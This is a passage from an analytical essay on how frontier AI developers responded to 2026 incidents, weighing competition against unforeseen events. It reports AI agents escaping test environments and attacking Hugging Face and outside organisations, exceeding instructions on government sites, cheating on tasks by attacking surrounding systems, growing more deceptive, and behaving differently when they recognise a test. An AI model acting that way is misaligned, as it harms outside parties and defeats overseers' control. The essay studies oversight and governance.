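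Landolt and colleagues define the laboratory's payoff as the defender's welfare minus what the laboratory loses by delaying public release. They find that an early release to defenders alone is best for both the defender and the laboratory across the range of estimates they try. Anthropic made the same choice before the paper came out, and the paper cites Mythos Preview as a reason to study the question, so the match isn't a successful prediction. A panel of language models supplied the estimates of how much AI helps each side.

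The model includes only one laboratory, so the attacker stays a generation behind for as long as that laboratory waits. In practice, the head start ends when a rival releases something equally strong. In mid-April, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests from people testing their own systems. OpenAI said it wasn't appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and that it wanted to reach as many verified defenders as possible. It demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to US officials on 21 April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*. Anthropic cited attackers, not OpenAI, as the reason for its restriction, but OpenAI's progress limited how long that restriction could help.

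### The June export-control order

In June 2026 a White House executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls, the rules on what American companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

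Of the year's cases, this is the closest to a pure contextual shock, because Anthropic would have had to obey regardless of where its rivals stood. For the same reason, it is little evidence of how developers make decisions, as Anthropic might not have held anything back by choice.

The rivals' behaviour could be more informative. A developer that watches its rivals might relax its schedule when its strongest competitor's best models are off the market, or it might hurry to win over the customers who lost access to them. The government's request to OpenAI undermines this comparison because it held back the rival whose reaction would have mattered most.

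### The attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July, an AI agent based on two OpenAI models left the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing it and attacked Hugging Face, according to B360 Nepal's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after its tools launched cyberattack*. At the time, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and didn't monitor every run in which a model could use software tools.

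In response, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also isolated risky work more strictly and extended its monitoring, which now adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI says the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

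Anthropic had similar trouble, disclosing in late July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. But of the two companies, only OpenAI paused some of its work. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

This comparison gives the unforeseen account some support. If developers paused mainly when they had a comfortable lead, we might have expected Anthropic to pause, since it had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Instead, OpenAI paused, after an accident of its own. But revenue is an imperfect measure of AI capability, OpenAI's accident may have been more serious, and Anthropic may have been right about its guardrails.

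### Astra and the two-week pause

OpenAI had already described its next problem in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. The framework sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on them given only a general goal.

On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*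 (2026).

On 18 August OpenAI revealed that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. The company's largest planned run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted the largest run on 28 August.

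By 1 September, OpenAI was convinced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. Astra had achieved a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced security functions.

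OpenAI has given two accounts of why it paused training. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The article adds that the framework had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level. In September OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to harden its systems. The accident and the test results came about three weeks apart, and the company has cited both as reasons for urgency. Outsiders can't tell how long it would have paused for either one alone.

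The work seemed to help in OpenAI's own tests. In one, researchers gave models very hard security tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But on 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so its behaviour outside simulations is uncertain. Even so, the result raises doubts about whether OpenAI had waited long enough.

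### A second halt and a cancelled release

On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Five days later the company disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. Within hours it announced that it had paused training of its latest models, as Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

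OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and no longer allows internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

During the halt, on 28 September, OpenAI also announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model was more persistent at completing tasks than earlier models, but also more prone to deceive people and exceed its instructions.

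Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Jackson says that OpenAI scrapped the release. Both descriptions are reasonable, because OpenAI dropped this version but kept the underlying model for later ones. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests.

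The GPT-6.1 decision doesn't quite fit either kind of unforeseen driver. The model was harder to control than OpenAI wanted, which isn't the same as being stronger than expected, and no outside event forced the company to act. But OpenAI was still responding to news about its own model rather than about a rival.

OpenAI could have had other motives, given the timing. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and OpenAI was holding its annual developer conference, so it had an audience for a display of caution. Jackson expects people to call the decision a publicity stunt but isn't persuaded, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The cancellation also put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, since some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

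### How far developers could see these events coming

OpenAI foresaw the general trend toward greater cyber risk. In exercises that test hacking skill, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models*. In December, OpenAI warned of "high" risk. In February 2026, it deployed the first model that it treated as having reached the High level, one step below Critical. Astra followed six months later.

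It is much harder to predict when a model will master a particular task. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole intrusion 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady progress on single steps would therefore look like a jump in a test of whole intrusions. This may partly explain why Mythos Preview could finish an intrusion that earlier models could not.

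Thresholds can also make progress look more sudden than it is. A model just below the Critical level may be almost as dangerous as one just above it, but OpenAI's obligations change at that threshold.

The rate of improvement can also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, a capability expected in a year under the old trend would arrive in about six months. A company that reviews its safeguards twice a year would face about twice as much new capability at each review.

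METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI helping with the research. It also found that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration, so a developer can misjudge its pace even with the best data. Rivalry makes surprises even harder for outsiders to anticipate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

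Accidents become easier to foresee as more of them happen. When OpenAI halted training in September, it said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. A company that expects occasional halts can allow for them in its schedule. The models with fixed plans would then describe its behaviour better than they described the July accident.

### Earlier plans and present rivals

OpenAI had committed to pausing at the Critical level before it knew when a model would reach it. The timing of the August finding was a surprise, but the response was partly planned. When OpenAI first published its framework in 2023, it couldn't know how close its rivals would be in August 2026. If it simply followed the plan, its decision to pause didn't depend on how close they were.

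But the framework guided OpenAI's response without fully determining it. OpenAI decided for itself when Astra's safeguards were good enough, and competition could influence that judgement. By 18 August it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and said it needed a broader approach.

A leading developer that pauses in the hope that its rivals will too should resume once they carry on. Axios reported Anthropic's position on 19 August, but OpenAI kept its largest run on hold until 28 August and restarted it only after introducing new security requirements. OpenAI therefore seems more likely to have paused to fix a problem than to wait for a rival, although nine days is a short time to judge by.

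Competition may still have shortened the repairs. OpenAI restarted its largest run while it was holding back some smaller experiments, which could mean that it was anxious to keep up or that it had secured the largest run first. METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities after training had resumed, but that is equally hard to interpret, because no developer can wait until its systems are perfect. It would help to know how much time OpenAI's safety staff had asked for before each restart.

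OpenAI may also have been trying to satisfy lawmakers. Condon describes lawmakers pressing for slower development, though Trump said in September that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". A pause meant to head off regulation would be calculated, but it wouldn't be a response to what OpenAI expected rivals to do. Not every pause that served OpenAI's interests therefore fits the strategic account as defined here.

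### What the delays cost

None of the delays with known dates lasted much more than a month or so:

| Case | Delay | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control order | 19 days without two models | Exact |
| Pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks | OpenAI's figure, for some training only |
| Largest OpenAI run | At least 10 days | It was still on hold on 18 August and restarted on 28 August |
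| Release of GPT-6 Astra | At most 27 days | The time from the public finding to the release; the original date is unknown |
| September halt | 6 to 11 days | Depends on whether it began with the escape or the announcement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Roughly a month | An October release gave way to a different model in November |

The table omits the restriction on Mythos Preview because it lost Anthropic sales rather than making it miss a date. OpenAI took advantage by presenting itself as the more open supplier of security tools. But Anthropic was well ahead of OpenAI in revenue by the end of July, so neither the restriction nor the June order did it any obvious lasting harm.

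The marketplace sales in the last section give a rough idea of how much OpenAI's pause could have helped its rivals. In those sales, a month's lead multiplied the ratio of a developer's share to a rival's by about 1.27. If OpenAI had made no progress at all for two weeks, its rivals' shares would have grown by about 12% relative to its own. With Gan's value for a month's lead, a rival's odds of winning the lasting prize would have improved by less than 4%. OpenAI stopped only some of its training, so its rivals probably gained less than this.

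Rivals kept working, but there is little sign that they sped up to exploit the delays. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week that GPT-6 Astra came out. Since a frontier model takes months to train, most of the work on those updates had probably begun before OpenAI's August finding. Jackson warns that Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business have huge incentives to push past safety concerns and release their newest models, but this argument about motives is not evidence that they did so.

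These pauses show that an accident or a worrying test result can briefly stop a developer while its competitors carry on. The pauses were too short to give other companies much chance to overtake, and no developer chose to risk losing its place by stopping for longer.

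## Whether promises of restraint held against competition

Developers had made written safety promises well before the pauses of 2026. A company makes such a promise without knowing how close its rivals will be when it has to keep it. If it later weakens the promise because rivals are catching up, that supports the strategic account. New promises after an accident or an unexpectedly strong model support the account based on unforeseen events.

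### Promises that became weaker

When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without similar protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause within a day.

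The clause is a written example of a strategic driver, because it makes OpenAI's precautions depend on a rival's conduct. Its conditions are also weaker than they look. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rival's unprotected system raises the yearly chance of a terrible attack by 8 percentage points, and a second unprotected system adds only 1 point more because most people who would misuse it can already use the first. OpenAI could then honestly conclude that relaxing its safeguards would add little risk, although the same step would have added 8 points before the rival's release. The promise to stay more protective doesn't help much either, since a developer can be slightly stricter than the most careless company and still fall far below its own earlier standard.

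The clause can reasonably be defended because strict safeguards inconvenience customers and protect fewer people once an equally dangerous system is freely available. Similarly, in Polborn's model of a shared danger threshold, a player that is more careful than the boldest one makes nobody safer.

Anthropic weakened a promise too. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but in 2026 the company removed the commitment to do this unilaterally. In an essay published around June, the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, argued that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the public deliberation that is missing (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It also argued that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave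 everyone less safe". Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did so as well.

The company had promised restraint whatever others did, and it now promised restraint if others joined. This fits the strategic account well, because a player in the coordination game would make the same change if it expected its rival to race. The new promise could still be useful, because it gives rivals something in return for slowing down, which an unconditional pause doesn't. In the November essay, Amodei adds that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But that depends on the company's own judgement, and he sets no threshold that outsiders could check.

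Evidence of shorter safety testing is harder to interpret. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers less time to test models. OpenAI's account of its revised framework from the same month gives no testing times but describes a "faster cadence". The company said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. It said experts would continue to investigate in more depth.

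Automated tests may cover more in a night than people cover in a week, so a shorter testing period isn't necessarily less careful. But experts still need time to look for dangers that nobody has written a test for. A developer with no competitors would also have shortened its testing as automation improved, so the reports don't show how much of the change came from competition.

### How much the written promises commit developers to

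The nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), used 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The researchers acknowledge that low scores are natural in a young field, but the wording of the frameworks is a more serious problem. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. A developer can therefore give in to competitive pressure without breaking its promises. Several companies also measure risk relative to competitors, as in OpenAI's clause, and the researchers warn that this could weaken standards across the industry.

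Some commitments appear to have become weaker without a clear justification. The companies don't consistently list their changes and explain them, so outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Stelling and colleagues also caution that written commitments may not reflect what companies do. Events in 2026 support this. OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its safeguards, yet it paused work on Astra in August. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own, but in November it delayed its next model on its own.

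Most of the companies score near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on dangers listed in advance, such as biological weapons and hacking. An agent that attacks an outside company during a test does not fit well on such a list, so developers had to work out much of their response to the 2026 accidents afterward. This supports the view that the accidents were unforeseen, at least for events that no threshold covered.

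Law could make the promises harder to abandon. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company with yearly revenue of $40 billion, roughly OpenAI's rate in August 2026, takes in $1 million every 13 minutes. Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives cautious ones a reason to promise less.

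### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading AI companies signed an open statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). This is direct testimony for the strategic account, and it deserves more weight than a chief executive's speech because the signatories were describing a weakness in their own companies' decisions.

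Pressure inside Anthropic grew in September. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) recounts that a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that people building these systems sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of this happening within ten years at above 10%.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* a few days later, on 12 September, citing the faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet, and he urged every developer to behave as if the accident had been its own. His plan had three steps:

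- Each company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

The essay also says that slowing down is more useful now because safety researchers can learn much more from today's models. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, Amodei argues, developers would have had little use for the time because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing more attractive even if the danger and the rivals stay the same. A developer could have foreseen years in advance that stronger models would make safety research more productive, so this reason doesn't fit the explanation based on unforeseen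 events. It isn't a strategic driver either, since time for research would also be more valuable to a monopolist.

On the day the essay appeared, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said they agreed with it. Microsoft head Satya Nadella also agreed within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and said that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "conspiracy".

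The quick agreement is weak evidence of how any of these companies would behave. In the coordination game, a developer that wants mutual restraint gains by saying so, but one that plans to keep racing also gains by saying it if its rivals then slow down. Huang's dissent is easy to explain, since Nvidia sells chips to all the racing developers and would sell fewer if they slowed down.

### Whether competition spreads good practice

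Amodei justifies competing at the frontier by arguing that it can produce a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a responsible practice to avoid losing recruits, customers or public approval.

A small payoff table shows when this would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety practice costs a company 2, and that a company adopting it alone wins recruits worth 5 from its rival. If both adopt it, neither wins any recruits. A's payoff comes first:

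| | B adopts the practice | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the practice | −2, −2 | 3, −5 |
| A does not | −5, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each company does better by adopting the practice, whatever the other does. When both adopt it, each bears a cost of 2 and gains no advantage over the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the companies, but the public benefits. If the practice cost 6 instead, neither would adopt it, because the recruits gained would be worth less than the cost.

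By this reasoning, competition should spread practices that require little sacrifice and are easy for recruits to see. It is much less likely to spread a slowdown, because a company that slows down loses part of its market. Amodei's own plan fits this pattern, since he offered outside evaluators unilaterally but asked for coordination on speed.

Independent evaluators provide the best available test of the argument. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information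 and ask for delays.

OpenAI followed Anthropic's commitment about two months later, as one would expect in a race to the top. But OpenAI had just had the industry's most serious accident and had its own reasons to invite outsiders in. It had also promised the White House in late September to accept an outside auditor. Copying, the accident and government pressure could each have led to the November agreements. Google, Meta and xAI signed the same White House accord without having had OpenAI's accident, so their actions could help distinguish these explanations. If they also grant employee-like access and the right to publish, which go beyond an ordinary audit, copying becomes a more likely explanation.

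Other practices have spread slowly. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk, and the median score on that criterion was zero. These figures cover one point in time, so they don't show whether the gap was closing, but competition had clearly not spread the best practices through the industry by the time of the study.

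*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but that its overall strategy is deeply flawed. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top, which encourages rivals to join both races. He believes even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate, and if so, that is a poor trade. He adds that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise a practice merely to fit in, which gives other companies a false idea of what recruits value.

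Amodei concedes in a footnote that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front, though less powerfully. If a close second could spread good practice almost as well, the argument would justify staying near the frontier but not pushing it forward. Nobody has measured how much influence Anthropic gains by leading.

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that developers of frontier models should set up four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

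- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although it allows that governments may eventually write the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

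Accidents shaped much of the accord's content. Mascellino connects its wording on breaking into other systems to disclosures by three signatories. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own. Without the summer's accidents, the companies might still have signed an accord, but it probably wouldn't have included a promise about breaking into other systems.

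None of the accord's terms limits how fast a company may advance, and in Gan's model audits alone don't change the speed of the race. A company loses little by accepting audits if its rivals accept them too, so the accord resembles the practice in the payoff table that requires little sacrifice. In early December, the White House set a 31 December deadline for creating the internal teams and hiring the auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start work before anyone has agreed on what they should measure.

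### The antitrust obstacle

American competition law makes an agreement on speed much riskier for companies than an agreement on audits. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they treat some kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

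The legal risk depends on the design of the scheme, as Felstead explains using a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their proposal, a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then pause work on similar models. The risk is low if each company decides for itself, because it has made no agreement, and high if the companies sign a formal contract to pause. It falls in between if each company contracts separately with the same auditor.

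The law therefore discourages the measures that make a pause credible, because binding promises, ways for developers to check on each other and penalties for cheating would all help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

A court might not accept safety as a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competing on price would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause triggered by tests for catastrophic danger, but a company could spend years in court finding out, and could have to pay three times the damages if it lost. Felstead warns in an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that this risk may deter even cooperation with clear benefits.

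Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, arguing that an agreed slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that their complaint contains no internal documents and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

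Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver proves the companies understood the legal risk, and that the decision to go ahead proves intent.

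The allegation is unproven, and companies may discuss testing methods without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. But the suit shows how the law can discourage even informal signals that would help in a coordination game. A company that says "We will slow down if you do" gives a rival a reason to hold back, but a plaintiff's lawyer can read the same statement as an offer to collude.

Government help seemed unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, Huamani reports. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption, whereas Amodei's essay asks for a narrow waiver. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds, because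 obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Amodei's November essay asks for legislation that includes speed limits, which would also avoid the problem.

Antitrust law may explain why the companies signed no pact on speed, but it doesn't explain why each of them kept going, since it has never stopped a company from slowing down alone. Felstead points out that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI companies in 2023 to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. He attributes this to each company doubting that the others would follow.

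### What the companies did after calling for a slowdown

In November, two months after their leaders endorsed a slower pace, Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The calls for a slower pace had not yet visibly changed what customers could buy, though the releases don't strictly contradict them. Amodei had written that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and much of the work on both models had probably begun before September. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before describes October, so it can't reflect anything the company did later.

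Anthropic then announced several unilateral steps on 30 November, which Amodei describes as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The company delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Parekh reports that the start moved from November to January at the earliest. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

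Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work during that time. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next.

A two-week wait would slow that loop only a little. In the marketplace data, Anthropic releases a frontier model about every 101 days. Even if work on each model couldn't begin without the previous one's help, the wait would lengthen the cycle by only 14%. Researchers can keep working with the older model, so the actual effect should be smaller. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which would lengthen the cycle by 59% to 89% on the same assumption. The company thus accepts a short wait on its own but wants a much longer one for everybody, as the strategic account predicts.

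The six-week delay puts Anthropic at a greater disadvantage. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. If the next model came out a full six weeks late, the marketplace estimate from OpenRouter implies that a rival's share would grow by about 40% relative to Anthropic's. Under Gan's smaller value for a month's lead, the delay would improve a rival's odds of winning the lasting prize by about 11%. Both figures overstate the loss if Anthropic makes up some of the time later, for instance because it has more chips by January.

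### Publicity, protection and the critics

Several critics think the calls mainly served the companies that made them. Trent writes that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship but "functions like a moat", and that Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Critics had already doubted Anthropic's slowdown proposal earlier in the year. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't believe it was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going "full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

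The objection that a policy would protect incumbents is strongest against an exemption that lets leading companies legally agree to slow down, because they could also agree on other things and customers would have few alternatives. The objection is weaker against the proposed legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and so wouldn't burden a small start-up. However, the rules would begin to apply to a company that had nearly caught up just as it became a threat to the leaders.

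Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics some support. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. About a month later, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The company may have changed its mind, or the draft may have been a compromise it thought Congress would accept. Either way, its private draft and its public principles differed on how strictly states could regulate it.

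Publicity alone is a poor explanation for the November steps, because moving over 100 people and delaying a major training run costs far more than publishing an essay. Investors didn't seem worried by the cost. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Perhaps investors thought better security was worth the delay, or that the delay was too short to matter. One morning's trading is weak evidence that a company can sometimes please the market by holding back, which would make restraint easier to sustain.

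### What the six-week delay was a response to

The delay is the hardest of these decisions to classify. Amodei says that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. It was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment. The delay therefore had no immediate unforeseen trigger, unlike OpenAI's pauses. The events Amodei cited in September as reasons for wanting a slower pace may still have led to it indirectly.

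The delay may also have a strategic explanation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may wait for its rivals in the hope of pacing together later, and Anthropic announced its delay in an essay that asked for rules on everyone's speed. CA23 gives a less generous version, in which Anthropic races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then uses its lead to do alignment research. CA23 predicts that the lead will be less than a month by then, so a six-week pause would more than erase it. If Anthropic is instead three months ahead, the pause would use up about half its lead.

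Outsiders also can't be sure that the run would otherwise have started in November. A shortage of chips or an unfinished design could have caused the same delay, and the company would still have had reason to describe it as caution. METR's evaluators may settle this if their access covers the original schedule and Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

How the delay ends will be better evidence than the reasons given at its start. Amodei has said Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary. If the company starts in January with its security work unfinished because a rival has moved ahead, competition will have limited its restraint. If it extends the delay despite a rival's progress, that would count against the strategic account. If it finishes the work on time, a January start will not show which of the two explanations is right.
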